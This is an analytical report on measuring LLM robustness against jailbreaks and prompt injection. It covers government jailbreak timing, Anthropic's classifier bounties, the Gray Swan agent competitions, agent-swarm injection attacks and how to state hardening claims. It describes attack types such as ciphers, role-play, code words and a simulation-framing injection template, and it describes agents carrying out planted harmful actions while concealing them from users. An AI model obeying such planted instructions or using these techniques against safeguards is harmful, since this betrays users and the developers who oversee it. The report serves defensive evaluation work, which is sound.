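An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. If an attack works on only one in ten breakable defences, its failure is weak evidence that a defence is sound. The basic check is to run the same attack, with the same budget, on the model without the defence and see whether it succeeds. In Nasr and colleagues' experiment on GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack fails this check and their search passes it.

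Passing this check is necessary but not enough. Derya and Sunar's first attack worked on the model, but they hadn't yet adapted it to the detector. Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive only if the attacker constructs it after the defence is completely specified. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker has to start again with knowledge of the new version. An attack that helped to shape the defence can't also serve as its final test, because the developer has already fitted the defence to it.

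Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that an attack on an image classifier is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attacker without access to the model's internals does better than one with access.
- An attacker who may change the image without limit still doesn't always succeed.
- Random guessing finds successful attacks that the search missed.
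- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase the success rate.

These signs help find bad tests, but a bad test may show none of them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient proof, although it doesn't cover every form of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said the list might be incomplete.

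Language-model tests need similar caution about when to stop, because a search that has levelled off may still have missed successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues' search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. It failed on 31% of the 29 combinations that people also tried, while people found successful attacks on all 29. A test that uses several different methods, and counts a task as broken if any of them works, is therefore more convincing than a longer run of one method.

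Inventors know their defence best, and Nasr and colleagues recommend that they spend time trying to break it by hand. But inventors also have the most to lose if they succeed, and they may overlook a weakness for the same reason they introduced it. Nasr and colleagues therefore ask them to make their defences easy for others to attack, for example by publishing the code. Derya and Sunar say they will release their code after peer review, which would let outside attackers try to break RTV without the 600-step limit.

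## What government tests, open competitions and released systems have shown

Attacks on companies' own systems are better evidence about released models than retests of single, mostly academic defences. Government testers, contestants in prize competitions and outside researchers have all carried out such attacks. In a few cases, their results can be compared with what the developer said beforehand.

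### Hours of expert work per jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. This is a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests about as accurately as a model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Breaking the first took 10 minutes of expert time, and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tried to break.

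Although the institute has tested more than 30 models, the 40-fold figure is based on only two, and the report doesn't give the number of testers. If each of the two times came from a single search with a constant chance of success per hour, there would be about a 2% chance of seeing an increase this large between two equally resistant systems. The 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. The second system was probably harder to break, but two times are too few to show how much harder.

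The times also cover different kinds of work. On the first system, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, while the second required a new one. Once someone publishes the new attack, others may also be able to apply it in minutes unless the developer blocks it.

The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as an improvement "between model generations", but the report doesn't name the two systems or say whether they came from the same developer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies says that jailbreaking the latest models took between about 30 minutes and five hours, depending on the company. If the two systems came from different companies, much of the 40-fold increase could reflect that difference instead of progress over six months.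 Davies also calls expert time a "pretty rough metric".

Resistance to one kind of misuse is also weak evidence of resistance to others. On a single model, Davies's team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. UK AISI says that some safeguards, such as a second model that monitors conversations, may look for only one kind of misuse. Safeguard coverage was uneven even within a category, and some malicious requests got an answer without any jailbreak.

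### Anthropic's classifiers in a closed test and a public one

Anthropic has run something close to a natural experiment on its Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate language models that check what a user sends and what the main model writes, and block anything that looks harmful. Anthropic trains them on examples that another model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed bug bounty in which invited participants earned money for breaking a prototype. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a revised system for a week, and it reported the results in a blog post also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

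| | Closed bug bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours in two months | About 3,700 hours in a week |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry after learning which answers had passed | Automatic grading during the challenge |
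| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Success on all questions | No submitted report | Four participants, one with a universal jailbreak |

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product. Anthropic then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and trained the classifiers from a smaller model. The revised version's refusal rate was only 0.38 percentage points higher than that of a model without classifiers.

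Before the public challenge, Anthropic tested its revised classifiers on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced their success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and no single way of rewriting the ten questions got them all answered. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers also protect against universal jailbreaks. In the public challenge, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

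The successful participants used existing types of attack, including ciphers, role-play and harmless code words for dangerous chemicals. Anthropic had already trained its input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, so it knew about at least one of these types.

Anthropic had also claimed, more cautiously, that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak but would make one far harder to find. The public challenge is consistent with this claim but doesn't measure the increase in effort, because nobody timed the same participants against the model without classifiers.

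The two results also don't establish that the revised system was weaker than the prototype. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the bug bounty, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If universal jailbreaks were found at the public challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, 4,720 hours would have a 28% chance of producing none. By the rule of three, the bounty rules out only rates above about one per 1,600 hours. Both calculations assume that every hour is equally productive, although participants learn as they go. The topic, the feedback and the participants changed along with the classifiers, so any difference in resistance could have several causes.

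The bug bounty also exposed weaknesses outside the classifiers. Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged the answer. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the automated judge, for example with very long answers that happened to contain many of the expected terms.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer version that refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But if attackers found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as in the public challenge, there would be a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours, so this result is weak evidence that the new version is harder to break than the one from February 2025. The low refusal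 rate does show that the new version didn't resist attacks as the prototype did, by refusing a large share of all requests.

### Open competitions on AI agents

Competitions provide many more attempts and expose many models to the same attackers. The security company Gray Swan ran a month-long competition in spring 2025, with AISI as a sponsor and judge. The targets were agents with tools such as e-mail or a shop's ordering system. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model eventually failed on every type of behaviour tested.

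In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), calls these 62,000 vulnerabilities. They are successful attempts, and many used the same templates with small changes, so the number of distinct weaknesses is much smaller. The successes are about 3.4% of all attempts, while the competition paper's average success rate of 12.7% is per user session.

Gray Swan held a second competition in late 2025, limited to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants planted instructions in material such as e-mails, code files and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Of 271,588 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini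 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

The organisers hid the models' names so that a model's reputation couldn't attract or deter participants, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Participants still chose how long to spend on each model. Successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so a longer competition would probably have produced more of them.

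### Whether the rankings held on other attacks

The ranking of developers held between the two competitions, with Anthropic's Claude models the most resistant in both, although the second used newer models and new scenarios. Exam scores predicted resistance poorly. In the second competition, the correlation between a model's score on GPQA, a difficult science exam, and its attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. UK AISI similarly found that GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness among models in the first competition. Panfilov and colleagues found a stronger trend with automated attackers, but they excluded four unusually resistant models. In the competitions, differences in how developers train and protect their models seem to matter more than general capability.

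Dziemian and colleagues also selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two others. The ranking mostly held. Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 2.5%, while the rates for Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier were 53% and 51%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the weakest by a wide margin, was no longer last, with a rate of 45%. Its poor result in the competition was partly due to tasks in which the agent operates a computer through its screen, where attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time.

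This is a weaker test of prediction than a new competition would be, because the attacks came from the same participants and scenarios. Each model was also tested on the attacks that had already succeeded against it, and there were more of these for vulnerable models. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks worked against Opus 4.5. Forty-four of the attacks had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5, and at least half of those worked again, making up about a third of its failures.

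Attacks transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than in the other direction. Attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, but none that succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weaker ones will therefore see very few successes, even if the model is vulnerable to attacks designed for it.

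One person's discovery can also affect many models. The most widely applicable template told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With minor changes, it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the four most widely applicable templates came from a single participant, so if a few people had not taken part, the results for several models could have looked noticeably better.

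Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, so a more skilled attacker could exceed them. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against reading the rates as measures of security in actual use.

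According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. Gray Swan is also running a three-week bug bounty against agents in companies' production software, a setup closer to what customers have.

### What happened when a stronger attacker arrived

By autumn 2026, the newest models had become very resistant to attacks from these competitions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude failed less than 1% of the time. Google had published a paper in 2025 on training Gemini to recognise prompt injections, and the fixed set of competition attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. These figures don't show how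 much the training contributed to the drop, because the two models differ in other ways and nobody tested either one without it.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested whether models that resisted the competition attacks would also resist a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that searched for injections together and shared notes. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the model take an action unrelated to the user's request, usually one that was harmless in itself. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the agents succeeded, for each Gemini model used to run them.

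| Target | 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 tries | 4 Argon attacks, 150 tries | 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

The weaker attacker never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon. A tester who had only that attacker would have concluded, using the rule of three, that the model fails in at most about 3% of similar scenarios. The stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of the scenarios with the same number of tries, and in 34% with about twice as many.

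The ranking was a much better guide than the rates, since the four models come in the same order in every column. However, Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash are too close to separate, and two even weaker attackers reversed their order. A developer could have used the weaker attacker to learn that 4 Argon was the most resistant of the four, but not to predict how often it would fail.

The experiment doesn't explain the whole gap between these rates and the results on competition attacks. A model may refuse a competition attack because it recognises the requested action as harmful, but recognising harm usually didn't help in this experiment. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the filters that Google places around its models. In a separate test with these filters on, a different attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with 25 tries at each. The tasks and the number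 of tries also differed, so comparing the two tests doesn't show how much the filters help.

### Developers' figures for released models

Anthropic and OpenAI report their tests differently, which makes it hard for customers to compare their products. According to the news site VentureBeat, Anthropic reports attackers' success rates over many attempts, while OpenAI reports resistance to a single attempt. Against Claude Opus 4.5, an automated attacker from Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63.0% with 100. VentureBeat attributes these figures to coding tasks, but it gives the same 4.7% for a general prompt-injection benchmark, so it may have mixed up two tests.

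These rates also show that a single-attempt rate is a poor forecast of the rate after many attempts. If every scenario had a 4.7% chance of failing on each attempt, the formula for repeated attempts would predict 38% after 10 attempts, fairly close to the reported rate, but 99% after 100. The reported rate after 100 attempts was 63%, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others, as in the experiments on repeated sampling.

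VentureBeat also reports that the automated attacker never succeeded against Opus 4.5 on tasks in which the model operates a computer, even after 200 attempts. In Gray Swan's second competition, people succeeded on 1.1% of their attempts in this kind of task, which was the model's weakest area. The two results are compatible because Opus used extended thinking only in the automated test, and the scenarios differed. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat one attacker's 0% success rate as a prediction about other attackers. The gap between Anthropic's two browser tests of the same model is another.

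Outside testers also attacked OpenAI's GPT-5 after its release. VentureBeat reports that their success rate was initially 89% and fell below 1% within two weeks as OpenAI patched the system. VentureBeat doesn't say whether the second measurement used new attacks. If the testers reused the old ones, the drop shows that OpenAI blocked those attacks, but not how GPT-5 would handle different ones.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

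A reported safeguard failure led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release on June 9, 2026. The model launched with what Anthropic considered its strongest safeguards so far, including classifiers meant to block help with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When the US government learned of their report, it restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), who was running a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access on the evening of June 12.

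Anthropic agrees that the bypass worked but disputes its importance. In its tests, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It also says that it designed its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and that the bypass got through only requests of this kind. This account comes from the company whose product was suspended. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

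The case is consistent with Anthropic's prediction at launch that people would find some jailbreaks. An overall attack success rate would have been of little use to the government, because the dispute was about what one successful bypass allowed an attacker to do and whether other tools already allowed it. Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many harmful tasks they work for, how easily someone can use them in a real attack and how easily others can find them.

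The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's hardening claim covers only the one reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests.

### What reports from the field leave out

Tests and competitions have a known number of attempts, but reports about released systems usually don't. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

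reports = attempts × attack success rate × share of successes that someone reports

Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts in a month, 1% succeed, and victims or researchers report one in ten successes. The developer receives 100 reports. After an update, attackers switch to a method that succeeds 2% of the time but is harder to notice, and people report only one in 40 successes. The developer now receives 50 reports and may conclude that the update halved successful attacks, when they doubled from 1,000 to 2,000.

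Attacks can succeed without users noticing. In Gray Swan's second competition, about half of the attacks that got Gemini 2.5 Pro to carry out the harmful action also produced a reply that met the concealment requirements. For Opus 4.5, about a quarter did. Users who read only the reply would not know there was an attack to report. People who jailbreak a model for their own purposes have even less reason to tell the developer, since a report would help the developer block their method.

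It is also hard to estimate a failure rate from known failures. The Amazon report showed that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of attempts, and nobody knows how many other people tried and failed. A month without reported failures after a release could mean that the safeguards work, that few skilled attackers have tried, or that those who succeeded didn't report it.

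Developers also change their systems in response to attacks. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the public challenge so that all participants would face the same system. It says that in normal use it would investigate suspicious users and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. A failure rate measured in June may therefore not apply to the system running in July. If attacks become less successful after a patch, the developer may have quickly repaired safeguards that were weak at release. Field data therefore can't test a prediction made before release unless the developer records which version each attack targeted.

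## What a report of improved robustness should contain

For others to check a hardening claim, the developer has to report more than two percentages. Suppose again that a developer claims an update cut successful attacks from 20% to 4%. This time the developer used 200 held-out attacks, of which 40 succeeded against the old version and 8 against the new one.

### Working through the claim

The fall is 16 percentage points. If the two sets of results are independent, its standard error is

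√(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.04 × 0.96/200) ≈ 3.1 points

and the 95% interval runs from roughly 10 to 22 points. In relative terms, the update stopped somewhere between 58% and 90% of the attacks that used to succeed. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, provided the attacks are independent of each other. If the 200 attacks are really 20 methods applied to ten requests each, and outcomes within a method have a correlation of 0.5, the interval widens to about 2 to 30 points. Readers need the number of distinct methods as well as the number of attacks.

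Each attack also had only one try. The 4% success rate after the update would rise to 87% with fifty independent attempts per goal if every goal were equally likely to be broken, but would stay at 4% if eight goals always broke and the rest never did. A report should therefore give the share of goals broken at several attempt budgets, such as 1, 10 and 50.

In a *paired* test, the developer runs the same attacks against both versions and reports what happened to each one. The same totals can hide quite different updates:

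| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on both versions | 8 | 0 |
| Worked only on the old version | 32 | 40 |
| Worked only on the new version | 0 | 8 |
| Worked on neither | 160 | 152 |
| 95% interval for the fall | 11 to 21 points | 10 to 22 points |

Pairing hardly changes the interval here. But update B may have introduced eight new weaknesses, which the developer would miss by looking only at the totals. Some of the eight could be due to chance, since a model's answers vary, so the developer should repeat those tests.

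The report needs fresh runs of the attacks on both the old and the updated version. If the developer picked attacks because they once beat the old version, their success rate would probably fall on a second run even without an update. In Gray Swan's second competition, up to half of the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 failed when the organisers tried them again.

The developer should choose the judge before the test and use the same one for both versions, although its error rates may still differ between them. With so few successes left, even a small error rate can distort the result. If the judge wrongly counts 3% of failed attacks as successes, about six of the eight remaining successes are mistakes. A test of this size produces only 400 answers, so people who don't know which version each answer came from could label them all.

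None of these attacks was adapted to the update. Suppose the developer also hires attackers who know how the update works and gives them 200 queries for each of 100 goals. They succeed on 70 goals against the old version and 60 against the new one. The success rate falls by 10 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to 23, so this test gives no clear evidence that the update helps against such attackers.

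A report should also give the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%. Suppose the update raises wrong refusals from 20 to 60 per 1,000 harmless requests. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, then in a million conversations the updated model stops 16 more of the 100 attacks but refuses about 40,000 more harmless requests, or 2,500 for each additional attack stopped. A company might accept this tradeoff for questions about nerve agents but not for a shop's customer service.

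With all these results, the developer could claim that the update blocks about four-fifths of the single attempts that used to succeed, and that the model now refuses four more of every 100 harmless requests. The results wouldn't show that the model is harder to break for someone who studies the update.

### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

Hardening claims range from narrow to very broad, and each needs a different test.

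| Claim | Least evidence needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The update blocks known attacks | A paired test with the same goals, attempts and judge, plus the rate of wrong refusals | The listed attacks still work about as often, or the fall disappears when people check the answers |
| The protection generalises to new attacks | Whole families of attack that the developer didn't use and outsiders selected, with results for each family | Success rates on new families are no lower than before |
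| The update raises attackers' costs | Equally skilled adaptive attackers working on both versions, with all time and queries counted, including failed attempts | Someone finds a cheap attack, or publishes one that others can reuse |
| Failure never exceeds a stated limit, even in the worst case | A proof that covers every input in a stated set, or a restriction that makes the harmful action impossible | One input in the set that breaks the limit, or a false assumption in the proof |

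For the second claim, the sample size is the number of families. If an update lowers the success rate in all ten held-out families, it could still fail to help in up to 26% of all families, at 95% confidence, even if the ten were sampled at random. Held-out families are rarely a random sample, because nobody has a list of all possible families to draw from.

The smaller the claimed increase in the time attackers need, the larger the test must be. If each attacker has a constant chance of success per hour, the developer needs about 33 successful attackers on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the time needed. For a tenfold increase, three or four on each version may be enough. A small red team can therefore support a claim of a very large increase but not a modest one.

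No amount of testing can establish the last claim, but a developer can sometimes make it true by design. An agent with no means of sending e-mail can't e-mail a password to a stranger, whatever hidden instructions it receives.

The first three claims also need a threat model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists seven types of attacker that a developer could name, including someone who can only send prompts, someone who optimises prompts over many queries, someone who controls a web page that the model will read, and an insider. A fall from 20% to 4% against an attacker who can only send prompts is weak evidence about the other types.

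### What existing guidance asks for

Much of this advice predates today's chatbots. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a checklist for people testing image classifiers. Under this checklist, they should state a threat model, assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, design attacks for that defence, and report accuracy on ordinary images. They should also release the code and the model, and check that doubling the number of search steps doesn't produce more successful attacks. An image counts as broken if any of the attacks fools the classifier.

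Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence only with attacks that its designers used in training. This is close to asking for held-out attacks, but they don't ask for a prediction about those attacks. They also call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy all of them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, set out five steps for developers of advanced language models:

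1. State what the safeguards have to prevent, and against whom.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep protection working over time.
3. Document evidence that they are sufficient, with third parties gathering or checking it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Combine the evidence and the plan into a justification, and share it with outsiders for criticism.

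The principles are voluntary and leave developers considerable freedom in the third step. Acceptable evidence ranges from red teaming to static tests on existing datasets.

In the United States, NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives a shared vocabulary and categories of mitigation. NIST's guidance on testing is newer and mostly unfinished. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a second public draft. NIST took comments until March 2026 on another draft, which covers benchmark tests and is also voluntary (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In August 2026, NIST (2026) opened a third draft for comment, which describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

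A NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) is more directly useful for the worked claim. It recommends statistical models that separate how difficult each test question is from how well each AI model performs. Developers could apply the same approach to attacks, to account for attacks from 20 methods being less informative than 200 independent attacks. But the report's examples are ordinary benchmarks, whose questions don't change in response to the model.

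International guidance has the same gap. A document on good evaluation practice from a network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES, July 2026) excludes both red teaming and the interpretation of results.

The European Union's AI Act is the only binding set of rules among these documents. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that these duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and that the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply. The office can request information and evaluate models itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*.

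Companies can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply, and the Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed it. But the code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The drafters expected the rules on systemic risk to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Every signatory must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A chatbot that leaks a shop's password would therefore normally fall outside the code.

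Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. They must give the AI Office a justification for releasing the model, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a change to a model requires a new report, they must finish the report before releasing the change.

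Two further provisions come close to requiring a check on predictions. Tests must have external validity, meaning their results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the tests. Signatories must also leave a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar past assessments were. A company can't know how accurate they were without comparing earlier predictions with later results, but the code doesn't require it to record those predictions or test them on held-out attacks.

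| Guidance | Status in October 2026 | Closest it comes to requiring a prediction on held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Voluntary advice from 2019 | Test with attacks not used in training |
| UK AI Security Institute principles | Voluntary | Reassess safeguards as new jailbreaks appear |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | Voluntary | Only supplies terms for describing attacks |
| NIST drafts on misuse risk and evaluation | Drafts, voluntary | No such requirement |
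| NAAIMES | Voluntary | Excludes red teaming |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with a later deadline for older models | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance | External validity, and a margin based on past accuracy |

None of them requires a developer to predict how held-out attacks will do and then report whether the prediction was right.

### From red-team hours to a claim about deployment

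A developer could follow all of this guidance and still not know how much harm to expect after release. A **safety case** is meant to address this problem. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, a definition that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes from a UK defence standard.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a case for a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The argument turns red-team effort into risk as follows:

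1. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-team members try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many each member has completed after each amount of time.
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost, which a separate team measures, and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives E(r), the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.
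4. A model of novices' behaviour converts the extra time into expected harm.

The conversion treats safeguards purely as a delay. If a novice makes Q requests a day on an unguarded assistant, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days, after which the novice has the same chance of success:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The delay reduces harm because some people give up. Suppose ten novices a year start a project that needs 100 requests and takes 20 days without safeguards, and 10% of those who persist to the end succeed. If 30% would persist for 20 days, the expected number of successes is 0.3 a year. If safeguards add 60 days and only 5% would persist for 80, the number falls to 0.05. Novices with no assistant might manage 0.02, so the guarded assistant adds 0.03 successes a year, compared with 0.28 for the unguarded one. The developer can multiply the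 added successes by the damage per success and compare the result with a limit set in advance.

The red team keeps working after release, and the developer promises to restore safety within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly removes all protection. In their example, risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices need time to complete their projects.

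The weakest assumption is that the red team's times are a cautious estimate of how long novices will need. Red-team members are probably more skilled than a typical novice, but a novice can use a jailbreak someone else has published, like the one that broke a system in 10 minutes in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Clymer and colleagues therefore let the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, which helps only if the team finds them about as early as the novices do. If the real delay in the example were 20 days instead of 60, and 15% of novices would persist for 40 days, the guarded assistant would add 0.13 successes a year, more than four times the estimate. The safety case still depends on a prediction about attacks that nobody has tested.

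The figures for novices' behaviour are almost as weak. Estimates of how many people would try and how long they would persist come from expert judgement, and the result is directly proportional to the number who try. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Their simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more people, although the publicity might.

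Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month for repairs is arbitrary, and the three months come from example settings. Neither figure is useful if the developer never learns of the jailbreak, or if the harm takes only a few requests. For example, a hidden instruction that makes an agent send out a company's files does its damage in one conversation. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats for future work.

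Even so, a safety case is better than a success rate alone, because critics can identify the assumption they reject and recalculate the risk.

### A test that could prove the prediction wrong

Developers can find out whether their predictions are any good by committing to them before the attacks take place. A prospective test would have four steps:

1. **Record.** The developer gives an outside body the vulnerability metric, its value for the old and new versions, the threat model, the attempt budget, the judging rules and a numerical prediction. This could be a range for the overall success rate and a probability of success for each goal.
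2. **Freeze.** The developer sets aside a copy of each version, with its filters, thresholds and system prompt, and doesn't change either copy. The public product can still receive repairs.
3. **Attack.** The outside body recruits attackers, assigns them at random to the two versions, and explains how each version's defences work. It pays for successes, and the developer has no say in the methods.
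4. **Score.** Judges who don't know which version they are looking at label the answers. The outside body compares the results with the prediction and publishes the comparison, whatever it shows.

One way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. Suppose the developer predicts a 4% chance for each of 100 goals, and attackers succeed on 30. The score is

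0.30 × (1 − 0.04)² + 0.70 × (0 − 0.04)² ≈ 0.278

Forecasting 50% for every goal would have scored 0.25, so this prediction was worse than an uninformed guess. A metric should also predict better than a simple baseline, such as assuming that the new version will fail as often as the last one did.

A single test can refute a prediction for one update, but it takes many tests to establish that a metric works. If researchers compare the predicted and actual improvements for ten updates, a correlation below about 0.63 could easily be chance. The EU code requires a new report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions. At that minimum pace, one company would take five years to produce ten results. An outside body could collect ten sooner by pooling results from several developers, if the developers agreed on common goals and budgets.

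The outside body can also test the frozen copies against attacks that didn't exist at the time of the prediction. A year later, it can invite new attackers and give them the same budget. If the success rate on the new version has risen from 10% to 50%, the original prediction became inaccurate within a year, and the developer knows to give the next one an expiry date.

The test would be expensive, and it could miss the best methods, because attackers working for prize money may save those for a more valuable target.

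### Whether full disclosure helps attackers

Developers may object, with some reason, that a report this detailed would be a manual for attackers. A working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous in itself, and attackers could use a list of the topics a filter doesn't cover to decide where to start.

Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defence should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They allow a defence to rely on a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, but a filter's threshold meets only the first, because an attacker may be able to find it by varying messages slightly and seeing which get through. If a robustness claim depends on hiding the threshold, the protection will probably weaken over time.

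There is a stronger reason to keep working attack prompts secret. Readers can judge most of the worked claim without them, but they do need the number of methods, the attempt budgets, the results for each family, the judge's error rates and the rate of wrong refusals. Publishing these gives attackers little they can use.

An outside body can hold the prompts and run them as a sealed test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a government scheme that uses the same arrangement, though not for red-teaming. The scheme started in July 2026 and scores models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that process images and text.

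A sealed test can leak when testers send attacks to a developer's own servers, because the developer can log the attacks, train the next version on them and report a large improvement. The EU code addresses this by prohibiting signatories from training on outside evaluators' inputs or outputs without permission. Scores also reveal information about the test if a developer submits many versions and keeps the best, so the outside body has to limit submissions and replace the attacks regularly.

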